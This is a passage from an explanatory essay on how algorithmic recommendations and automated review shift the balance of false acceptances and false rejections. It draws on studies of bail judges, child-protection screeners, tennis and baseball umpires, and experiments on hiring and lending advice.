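Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts that the tool used and asked it to recommend cash bail or release. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, as the tool's were. A newer model might weigh those facts better, but it would still have no other information about the arrestee.

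Ben-Michael and colleagues weigh the two errors separately and find that the judge working alone is better than the tool if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a wrongful release. Below that ratio, neither is clearly better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

This result is compatible with the mid-Atlantic study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed, so they tested how well the tool ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as they were, including its strict cut-off, which can lead to more mistakes than a judge makes even if the tool ranks people better.

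Suppose 25 of 100 arrestees would offend if released:

| | Judge alone | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|
| Receive cash bail | 25 | 50 |
| False rejections | 16 | 30 |
| False acceptances | 16 | 5 |
| All errors | 32 | 35 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 1.10 |

In this invented example, the tool is much better at telling the two groups apart, but it is so strict that it makes more errors overall. A more lenient cut-off would let the court benefit from the tool's better ranking. The real trial cannot show whether this happened. A simpler explanation is that the same judge heard the cases with and without advice, and that judge may have been unusually good.

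Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the recommendation. They found it was best to show it only when the risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would reduce the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

### Child-protection hotlines

When someone reports possible child abuse to a hotline, staff decide whether to investigate. Leaving the family alone is like releasing a defendant in a bail decision. A false acceptance is a report that staff dismiss although the child is in danger, and a false rejection is a needless investigation.

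De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a statistical model gave each report a risk score. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated these scores and found that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

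The screeners did not know about the fault, so they must have had other information that conflicted with the score. They knew, for example, what the caller had alleged. The study compares their decisions with the score the model should have shown, not with what later happened to the child. It therefore shows that people can catch miscalculated scores, which is easier than catching a correctly calculated prediction that turns out to be wrong.

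*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which teams of child-protection workers decided which reports to investigate, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. Children suffered less harm when the team had the score. This was not simply because those teams investigated the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that having the score let the teams concentrate on details of the report that the algorithm did not consider.

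This is the opposite of Dell'Acqua's prediction that people pay less attention when they have good advice. One difference is that the score summarised a family's past records but not the new allegation, so the teams still had something important to find out. Less harm suggests fewer false acceptances, or better help for the families the teams investigated. It is weaker evidence about false rejections, because a needless investigation can distress a family without sending a child to hospital.

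### Why judges agreed more often with advice to release

The mid-Atlantic judges' override rates, 12% for "release" and 54% for "detain", mostly reflect how lenient the judges already were. Judges who ignored the tool and released a random 83% of defendants would have overridden 17% of "release" recommendations and 83% of "detain" recommendations. The real judges' release rate was 5 points above their usual 83% after a "release" recommendation and 29 points below it after a "detain" recommendation.

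Some of the 29 points must reflect differences between defendants, since judges could see that those recommended for detention had longer criminal records. The change at the cut-off is a better measure of the tool's influence. Angelova and colleagues report that the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from "release" to "detain". The risk score on the judge's report also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop reflects both the score and the recommendation. Still, it is clear that judges took "detain" recommendations into account, even though they overrode most of them.

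The same caution about override rates applies to MIT Solve. Screeners there also accepted most cases when they had no advice, so they disagreed more often with advice to reject than with advice to accept. To find out which recommendation changes more decisions, researchers need to compare these cases with similar ones that screeners judged without a recommendation.

The law also encouraged leniency by directing the city's judges to release most defendants and detain only for a special reason. But the tool recommended detention whenever the predicted risk of a new arrest was high enough, even if the current charge was a misdemeanour. A judge could agree that someone charged with a traffic offence was likely to be arrested again and still think jail was too harsh. The people whom judges released against the tool's advice did have fewer past arrests and convictions than those they detained,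 and more often faced drug or traffic charges.

Other information pushed judges towards detention. Court staff recommended departing from the tool's advice in about 8% of cases, nearly always to suggest detention, and could also note concerns such as a threat to a witness. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. A defendant with a job to keep or a relative to stay with had little opportunity to say so. Judges were therefore more likely to learn of a reason to override "release" than a reason to override "detain", which makes their frequent releases against advice more striking.

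Judges overrode more than half of the tool's recommendations to detain, although fear of blame should also have made them reluctant to do so. This suggests that the fear was usually weaker than the legal presumption of release or the judges' own view that jail was unnecessary. The fear seems to have grown before elections, when judges followed more of these recommendations.

Kentucky's legislature set the cut-off so that judges were advised to be lenient with nine in ten defendants. If Albright is right about blame, a stricter cut-off would have protected fewer judges from it. With a cut-off of 4, a judge who released someone with a score of 10 would have had no lenient recommendation to cite if the defendant committed another crime.

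## When an algorithm checks the decision afterwards

The judges in the bail studies saw the tool's output before they decided, so it could affect both their estimate of the risk and their fear of blame. In professional tennis, the umpire first calls a ball in or out with no algorithmic advice about it. A player who disagrees can then ask for a check by Hawk-Eye, a camera system whose reading is final. If umpires call differently once players can challenge their calls, the cause must be the prospect of correction or lessons from earlier corrections.

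Tennis also avoids the problem of selective labels. Hawk-Eye records where every ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 mm, whatever the umpire called. Researchers can therefore count both false acceptances (wrong "in" calls) and false rejections (wrong "out" calls).

### Tennis before and after challenges

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues study 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008. In 109 of them, Hawk-Eye tracked the ball but players could not challenge. In the other 589, players had two or three challenges per set and lost a challenge only when the umpire was right. The data do not include the umpires' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a player hit the ball out but won the point, the umpire must have called it in.

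With challenges available, umpires called 49% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line, on either side, "in", up from 43%. For balls up to 20 mm out, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). For balls up to 20 mm in, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, but they also fell by 7.7 points for balls 20 to 40 mm in. The difference between the two sides of the line is statistically significant (p = 0.03).

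The overall error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points from about 14%, a change that is not statistically significant. The January 2024 draft presented the same estimate as an 8% fall in mistakes. It also emphasised the psychological cost of being overruled, and estimated that umpires cared twice as much about wrong "out" calls under review. A later draft by Almog and colleagues no longer opened with psychological costs, but still put the fall in mistakes first. The main finding of the 2026 version is the shift from one type of error to the other. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) describes the first draft and says that umpires became more accurate overall, which is a stronger claim than the latest evidence supports.

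### Why umpires might prefer to call a ball in

In tennis, a wrong "out" call is more awkward to reverse than a wrong "in" call. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" during a rally was out, the player who hit it loses the point. But an "out" call stops the rally, so when Hawk-Eye shows that the call was wrong, the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the challenger, in front of a crowd that has just seen the mistake on a large screen.

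A simple model shows how much this awkwardness would have to matter. Suppose both kinds of mistake cost an umpire 1, and a reversal costs an extra s. Let r be the chance that players get a mistake reversed. The umpire should call the ball in when the chance that it landed in exceeds

(1 + r_in × s_in) / (2 + r_in × s_in + r_out × s_out)

where "in" and "out" refer to the mistaken call. Without review, the threshold is 50%. Within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls and 22% of wrong "out" calls. If the two kinds of reversal were equally unpleasant, with s equal to 1, the threshold would rise to 52% and umpires would call slightly fewer balls in. They would call more in only if a reversed "out" call were at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call. If it were four times as unpleasant, the threshold would fall to 42%.

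The expected reversal moves the threshold in the same direction for every ball, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model the direction depends on the recommendation.

Umpires' calls after reversals offer some support for this explanation. Within a match, umpires called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call and fewer in after it reversed an "in" call. The shift associated with each additional reversed "out" call was 8.9 percentage points larger than the shift associated with each reversed "in" call (p = 0.03). However, players choose what to challenge, so reversals do not occur at random. When Almog and colleagues compared reversals with failed challenges, the extra shift was 11.5 points after a reversed "out" call and 6.7 points after a reversed "in" call, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.36).

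Umpires may also have learned from the corrections that they had been calling too many balls out. Before review, they made 8.3 wrong "out" calls and 5.6 wrong "in" calls per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line. Under review, the two errors were almost equally common. The raw counts imply that the criterion c fell from 0.06 to −0.04, close to the value that would minimise mistakes (about −0.06), and that sensitivity d′ rose from 2.19 to 2.30. Learning from the corrections might have produced the same change without any fear of embarrassment.

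For serves within 20 mm of the line, however, the overall error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32%, which learning does not explain. Wrong "in" calls increased by more than wrong "out" calls fell. For other shots within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 2.3 points, although this is only borderline significant. Kellogg Insight suggests that umpires already watched serves very closely, because they knew when and roughly where the ball would land. Extra attention could improve their calls during rallies but helped little on serves, where the shift in threshold had the larger effect.

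Nobody randomised the introduction of review, and nearly all the matches without it were played before those with it. The matches without review also came more often from top-tier tournaments, and the data do not identify the umpires. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.15). A leading official told them that umpires had received no instruction to call more balls in, so such an instruction is less likely to explain the results.

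### How the umpires' response changes the value of review

Players challenged only some of the mistakes, so review left many uncorrected:

| Errors per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | First calls under review | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" (false acceptances) | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrong "out" (false rejections) | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All errors | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

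A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might estimate the benefit by applying the correction rates to its umpires' existing mistakes. Correcting 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls would remove 3.68 errors per 100 close calls. The actual reduction was 4.86, because umpires also made fewer mistakes before any correction. If both kinds of error do equal harm and corrections are free, including the umpires' response justifies spending about 32% more on review (4.86/3.68).

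Review reduces both kinds of error compared with having no review. Compared with the tournament's simple forecast, though, the umpires' response to review left 1.57 fewer wrong "out" calls per 100 and 0.39 more wrong "in" calls. If a remaining wrong "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a remaining wrong "out" call (1.57/0.39), the forecast overstates the value of review.

The umpires' response can change whether the system is worth buying. Almog and colleagues use a reported price of $50,000 per court per week and assume 625 close calls in that time, or $80 per call. Suppose a wrong "in" call costs ten times as much as a wrong "out" call. If the forecast ignores the umpires' response, the system is worth buying when a wrong "out" call costs at least $386. Allowing for the response raises that threshold to $435. A tournament that put the cost at $400 would buy the system under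 the first calculation but not the second.

The result also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. If correcting an error does as much harm as leaving it, the only benefit is that umpires make 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 first calls in the raw data. Adjusting for differences between matches reduces this improvement to the 1.1 points reported above, which could be due to chance, so the 32% figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

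### Baseball umpires under review

Wimbledon replaced its human line judges with electronic calling in 2025, according to Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025), so Hawk-Eye no longer checks human line calls there. In American baseball, human umpires still make the calls. In a 2024 league survey, 47% of fans preferred a challenge system, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how the league developed its technology.

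Major League Baseball introduced its automated challenge system in 2026. When the batter does not swing, the umpire calls a "strike" if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a "ball" if it missed. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season. That figure is a poor measure of umpires' overall accuracy, because players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong.

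If calling a strike counts as acceptance, baseball umpires became stricter, whereas tennis umpires had become more lenient. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to August 2026 to estimate where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. In 2026 this boundary (the threshold, in signal detection theory) moved inwards by more than the earlier trend predicted, but the sharpness of the switch (discrimination) did not detectably depart from its trend.

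The effect on errors varied by type of pitch. For ordinary fastballs within three inches of the zone's edge, umpires wrongly called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in 2015–2025. They still wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches inside the zone. A stricter threshold for calling strikes should, by itself, have increased wrongly called balls, but umpires had been getting more precise for years, which probably offset the effect. For changeups, which are slower, wrongly called strikes fell from 41% to 20% and wrongly called balls rose from 13% to 18%.

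A wish to avoid having calls reversed would explain the opposite shifts in the two sports. Tennis umpires had been calling too many balls out, and baseball umpires too many strikes outside the zone that the machine now uses. In both cases, moving towards the machine's boundary reduces the chance of a reversal. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues on strike calling, refers to such a motive in its title.

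But baseball also changed its definition of the strike zone in 2026, to a flat rectangle with its top and bottom set at fixed percentages of the batter's height. Lee and colleagues measured all twelve seasons against the same rectangle, but umpires could have produced the same shift just by following the new definition. Every umpire started under both changes at once, so there is no comparison group.

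After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues did not detect this adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, although they could have missed a small one. The change over the whole season therefore probably did not build up from umpires' responses to their own reversed calls.

Review may also have reduced favouritism. Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helped them. In 2026, the differences between the strike zones called for star batters and for others narrowed.

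### What might happen in hiring and lending

Whether people raise or lower their threshold for acceptance depends partly on which of their decisions can be overturned. Almog told Kellogg Insight that if an algorithm could overrule a judge's decision to release a defendant, the judge might release fewer people. If an employer checked only its managers' rejections, the managers might instead accept more applicants to avoid being overruled.

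Suppose that among 1,000 loan applications, officers wrongly refuse 80 reliable borrowers and wrongly lend to 60 unreliable ones. The bank introduces an algorithm that reviews refusals, reverses a quarter of the mistaken ones and never reverses a correct one. The bank expects 20 fewer false rejections and no change in false acceptances. But officers dislike being reversed, so they approve more loans. They now wrongly refuse 60 reliable borrowers and wrongly lend to 90 unreliable ones. The algorithm reverses 15 of the mistaken refusals, leaving 45. The bank ends up with 35 fewer false rejections but 30 more false acceptances, so it loses overall if a bad loan costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a lost good one. In tennis, players could challenge both kinds of call, which limited the danger of officials shifting their errors to the kind that isn't reviewed.

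Review also corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices and contests. In baseball, when a call was wrong by one to three inches, the fielding side challenged it 31% to 65% of the time and the batting side 19% to 30%. In hiring, a wrongly rejected applicant has a reason to appeal but seldom knows how the other applicants compared, and an unsuitable applicant who got the job has no reason to complain. An appeals process would therefore find some wrongful rejections and hardly any wrongful acceptances, while an audit of new employees would do the reverse.

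Hiring differs from tennis mainly in the benchmark. Hawk-Eye measures where a ball has landed, and an umpire has little private information to justify disagreeing with it. A hiring algorithm only makes a prediction. Managers who expect it to check their decisions may try to guess its prediction and ignore what they learned in the interview, which would cause new mistakes that the check cannot detect. Almog and colleagues expect their results to apply best where the reviewing algorithm is highly accurate. If it is less reliable, people can reasonably argue that it was wrong, so being checked may affect them less.

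A recruiter would also be corrected without a stadium crowd watching, so embarrassment might matter less and the practical consequences more. Those consequences depend on when the correction comes. Before a post is filled, an employer can easily call a rejected applicant back for an interview. Once somebody else has started work, reversing the rejection may require a second post or a dismissal, and a manager who expects such a dispute has a reason to avoid whichever initial decision could lead to it.

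## Ways of presenting advice that change the balance of errors

An employer can also shift the balance of errors by changing what managers see before they decide. It could have the algorithm make fewer recommendations, replace a detailed score with a simple label, or ask managers to judge each applicant before seeing any advice. None of these changes requires a more accurate algorithm. In an experiment by McLaughlin and Spiess, the algorithm that gave the most helpful recommendations would have made worse decisions on its own than another algorithm.

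### Advice for cases where people are unsure

In the November 2026 version of their paper on human–AI complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess report an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type, a letter from A to E. Both facts together determined whether the applicant was good, and participants could look up how. The published figures imply this pool:

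| Job | Applicants | Good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 | 10 |
| Sales | 10 | 6 |
| Communications | 5 | 2 |

Participants could safely hire every engineer, so they needed help only with the other two jobs. Someone who used the job information perfectly would have been right 76% of the time, and so would an algorithm that used the personality types perfectly.

McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to receive either no advice or recommendations from one of four algorithms. The "predictive" algorithm recommended the decision that was right most often for each personality type. Three of the five type-E applicants were good, so it recommended hiring type E. But two of the good ones were engineers, whom a sensible participant would hire anyway, and only one of the three non-engineers was good. The "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of its calculations,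 so it recommended rejecting type E. The other two algorithms were versions of these that made no recommendation about types B and C.

| Advice | Correct decisions | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 17.8% | 12.8% |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 10.3% | 13.6% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Predictive, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 13.7% | 7.6% |
| Complementary, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 15.5% | 4.4% |

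(Errors are shares of all decisions. They follow from the reported accuracy and hiring rates, because 18 of the 25 applicants were good.)

People advised by the complementary algorithm made fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than unaided people, so the advice helped them tell good candidates from bad ones. They also did better than any algorithm could have done alone. A participant who followed all of the complementary algorithm's advice would have been right only 72% of the time, but participants overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, often to hire engineers. The predictive algorithm reduced false rejections slightly more but did not reduce false acceptances. It is the better choice for an employer only if a false rejection is at least 4.6 times as harmful as a false acceptance.

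To explain this result, McLaughlin and Spiess borrow from instrumental variables, a method for finding cause and effect. Economists have used it to study military service, for example, by comparing men selected by a draft lottery with men who were not. The lottery affects later earnings only by changing who serves, so the comparison measures the effect of service on men who served because of the lottery. Similarly, a recommendation affects a firm only by changing whom the manager hires. It has no effect if the manager would make the same decision whatever the algorithm recommended. A manager who does what the algorithm recommends "complies", and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody does the opposite.

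When both errors are equally harmful, the benefit of recommending "hire" is the number of good applicants the manager hires because of the recommendation, minus the number of bad applicants hired because of it. Applicants the manager would have hired anyway do not count. If the manager always hires engineers, recommending "hire" for type E changes only the decisions about the other three applicants. Two of those three are bad, so "reject" is the better advice.

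A real employer would find such an algorithm harder to design, because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what their participants knew. The people who receive the advice also have to understand it. Of the 961 participants with an algorithm, 376 got at least one question about it wrong, and among them the differences between algorithms were mostly not significant.

For employers who know less, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest basing recommendations on managers' past mistakes. If both errors are equally harmful, the algorithm should recommend hiring an applicant when most of the similar applicants whom managers rejected would have been good. It should recommend rejection when most of the similar applicants they hired were bad, and otherwise make no recommendation. Applied to the unaided participants' decisions, this rule would recommend hiring types B to E and make no recommendation about type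 A, because only 43% of the type-A applicants whom participants hired were bad. It would never recommend rejection. The rule is this cautious because people might follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

The rule also requires an employer to know how rejected applicants would have performed, which is the problem of selective labels. McLaughlin and Spiess offer an alternative that avoids it. The employer randomly assigns several algorithms and, for each type of applicant, keeps the recommendation that produced the best results. As in the Dane County trial, random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the employer needs to observe the performance of only the people it hires.

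### Fewer "reject" recommendations

An algorithm can also compensate for managers' fear of overriding it by recommending rejection less often, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose in their paper on recommendation-dependent preferences. It should recommend rejection only when the manager's own information would rarely change the decision, so that little is lost if fear makes the manager ignore that information.

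Their earlier example, in which an applicant is unsuitable if the manager's number and the algorithm's add up to 1 or more, shows the size of the effect. Suppose both errors are equally harmful and the manager is too afraid ever to override a "reject":

| Algorithm's recommendations | False rejections | False acceptances | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" for half of applicants | 15.6% | 3.1% | 18.8% |
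| "Reject" for a third | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| "Accept" for 40%, none for 40%, "reject" for 20% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

Recommending rejection less often reduces false rejections by more than it increases false acceptances. But the benefit nearly disappears when people are less afraid of hiring someone the algorithm said to reject. If a bad hire feels twice as bad after a "reject" recommendation, the best algorithm recommends rejecting 47% of applicants instead of 50%, and total errors stay at about 13.2%.

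The last row adds a "don't know" option for applicants with middling numbers. The manager can then use their own information without fearing blame for an override. But much of the improvement comes from the extra information, because three possible messages reveal more about the algorithm's number than two. Total errors would fall from 12.5% to 8.3% even for a manager with no fear of blame.

The hiring game shows that withholding recommendations can also increase false rejections. When the predictive algorithm made no recommendation about types B and C, false acceptances fell by 6 percentage points but false rejections rose by 3.4. The algorithm would otherwise have recommended hiring all ten applicants of these types, eight of whom were good. Participants could have worked out the right decision for each one from the job alone, but without a recommendation to hire, they rejected some of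 the good ones. Withholding only "reject" recommendations might have the opposite effect, but McLaughlin and Spiess did not test that.

Withholding advice on some cases may also change how people treat advice on the rest. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, in which people relied more on advice when they received it only some of the time. This can improve accuracy if the remaining advice is good. But if an employer withholds advice only in doubtful cases, its managers may become even less willing to question a "reject" recommendation. They must also decide the doubtful cases without help, which may take longer.

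### Replacing a score with a yes-or-no label

Detailed scores can be less useful than simple labels if people give the scores too much or too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose grouping scores into a few categories with carefully chosen cut-offs. With two categories, a loan officer learns only whether an applicant's score is above or below the cut-off.

Suppose an AI estimates the chance that each borrower will repay, and a loan officer has no useful information beyond what the AI knows. The officer should approve anyone with a score above 50%, assuming both errors are equally harmful. Instead, the officer averages the score with their own estimate. If scores above 50% average 75% and scores below it average 25%, the officer treats "above 50%" as 75% and "below 50%" as 25%:

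| Officer's own estimate | AI's score | Decision with the score | Decision with the label | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | Deny (45%) | Approve (55%) | Approve |
| 65% | 45% | Approve (55%) | Deny (45%) | Deny |
| 20% | 95% | Approve (57.5%) | Deny (47.5%) | Approve |

The label corrects the first two decisions by making weak evidence look stronger. But it also hides how strong the evidence is in the third case, so the officer turns away a borrower who would almost certainly repay. Whether the label helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

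Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 149 American loan specialists. Each judged ten applications in each of five conditions, and earned the same bonus for approving a borrower who had repaid on time as for denying one who had not. The AI was a prediction model trained on repayment records.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
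| AI's estimated chance of repayment | 70% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The 50% label improved decisions mainly by reducing false rejections, especially when specialists were unsure about an applicant. It also cut the time spent on each application by about three seconds, or 7%, compared with the full score.

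The other two cut-offs did no better than having no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong theorize that the best cut-off is usually close to the point at which the AI, deciding alone, would switch from denying to approving. That point was 50% in the experiment because the two errors counted equally. It would be 25% if wrongly denying a loan were three times as harmful as wrongly approving one. When asked to choose their own cut-off, many of the specialists chose one above 50%, so a bank that let its staff set the cut-off might lose the benefit.

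The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, more often than specialists in any of the conditions. The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so a simple label did not hide anything they needed to weigh against knowledge of their own. A hiring manager who has interviewed an applicant, however, may have good reason to override a weak "reject" but not a strong one, and a label makes the two look identical. The experiment also used only applications from people whose loans the lender had approved, so it did not include the kinds of borrowers the lender had always refused.

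### Choosing which cases to automate

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose a design without testing every possibility. They first measure V(x), how often people are right when shown an AI's estimate x of the probability of a "yes". If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Under their method, the AI decides the cases where this probability exceeds V(x), and people decide the rest.

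The shape of V also determines how precisely people should see the probability. If the graph of V curves upwards, like a bowl, people do better on average when they see the exact probability than when they see a rounded or grouped one. If parts of the graph curve downwards, grouping some probabilities can improve decisions. The graph could have this shape if a confident AI makes people much less careful.

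In the January 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to fact-checking. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with probabilities from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Participants could search the internet, but the model could not. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added useful information. When the AI was more confident, below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. Agarwal and colleagues then used these results to predict the accuracy of several designs, and tested them on new participants:

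| Design | Correct decisions | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, and people see its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

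All predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Dividing the work between people and the AI improved accuracy and cut the time needed by more than half, but showing people the AI's probability for the cases they still decided made almost no difference.

These results measure only overall accuracy, and automation could greatly change the balance of errors. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 applicants a 24% chance of being suitable. If it rejects them all automatically, it makes 24 false rejections and no false acceptances. People in the fact-checking experiment were right 73% of the time on cases with about this probability. If recruiters did equally well, they would make 27 errors, perhaps 12 false rejections and 15 false acceptances. Automation would then reduce total errors by three but double false rejections. Agarwal and colleagues' method can treat one type of error as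 worse than the other, but the employer would have to measure the two separately, which requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

The method also assumes that people respond only to the probability in the advice, not to its wording. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a law added a recommendation to risk scores they already had, so this assumption may fail when people fear blame. An employer could not safely use results from numerical scores to predict how managers would respond to a "reject" label.

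In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, a simple label led to better decisions than the exact score, but in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, three levels did about as well as the exact probability. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers could find information the AI did not have, while Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists could not. The three levels also gave more information than a yes-or-no label, because participants were shown each level as a probability (24%, 57% or 81%).

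### Arguments for and against

One-sided written rationales led screeners at MIT Solve to reject more proposals, so an obvious remedy is to give people the opposing argument as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this remedy with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. They judged whether each of eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model, was correct. Four were right and four were wrong.

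The first two columns below show how often people accepted these answers. The last two show what would happen if managers responded in the same way to 100 "reject" recommendations, half of them wrong:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 27 | 20 |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 29 | 13 |
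| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 23 | 16 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 27 | 13 |

Compared with a one-sided argument, arguments on both sides made people less likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. If the answer were a recommendation to reject a candidate, this would mean fewer wrongful rejections and more wrongful acceptances. For a recommendation to accept, it would mean the reverse.

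Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning were right as often as those who saw two-sided arguments (60.4%), and the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers they accepted was just as large. The two-sided arguments mainly made people more sceptical. Each group had only 25 participants, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point fall in acceptance of wrong answers compared with no explanation could easily be due to chance.

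Two arguments also take longer to read than one, and the screeners at MIT Solve already had too little time for one-sided rationales. An employer could limit the extra reading by showing both sides only for applicants near the cut-off.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Managers who record their own judgment first have to examine the applicant before they see the algorithm's recommendation. This should make them less likely to follow the advice without thinking and bring their mistakes closer to those they would make alone. With a strict algorithm, that would usually mean fewer false rejections and more false acceptances.

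The evidence is mixed on whether asking people for their own answer first works. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection made people rely less on wrong advice and improved accuracy. But guided reflection involves more than asking for a first answer. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the simpler version by asking specialists for an estimate before the second piece of information in 90% of cases and only afterwards in the other 10%. The timing did not systematically affect decisions. However, because the specialists usually had to give an early estimate, they may have formed one even when nobody asked.

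People may also become attached to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a study in which 27 participants answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answers. When a participant's answer differed from the AI's, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. Keeping a confident answer is sensible if confident people are usually right, but many participants in the face-judging experiments were overconfident. The puzzle study cannot show whether answering first made people more stubborn, because everyone in it answered first.

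Recording a first judgment also lets the employer see what the advice changed. Suppose managers initially accept 300 of 1,000 applicants. After seeing the recommendations, they reject 60 of these and accept 10 others. The employer knows that the advice made its managers stricter, and it can interview a random sample of the 60 to estimate how many were false rejections. However, managers must read every application before they get any help, and they may put little thought into their first answer if they know that advice is coming.

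### Telling people what each error costs

An employer could also tell its managers how harmful each error is. None of the experiments in this section tested that, because they all rewarded people equally for avoiding either kind of mistake. But Dreyfuss and Hoong found that most loan specialists approved applicants when they estimated the chance of repayment at above 50%, which was the right threshold for the bonuses on offer. Most of their mistakes came from poor estimates of the risk rather than from using the wrong threshold.

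This suggests that people can adjust their threshold when they know the costs, though an experiment would have to vary those costs to show how well. Learning the costs would take managers almost no extra time, but it would not improve their estimates.

The algorithm's designers also need to know how harmful each kind of error is. If an employer tells managers to accept anyone with at least a 25% chance of being suitable, an algorithm that recommends rejecting everyone below 50% will conflict with that policy. The relative harm of the errors can also determine which algorithm is best. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, the complementary algorithm produced the most correct decisions, but the version that gave no advice about types B and C would be better if a false acceptance were more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a false rejection.
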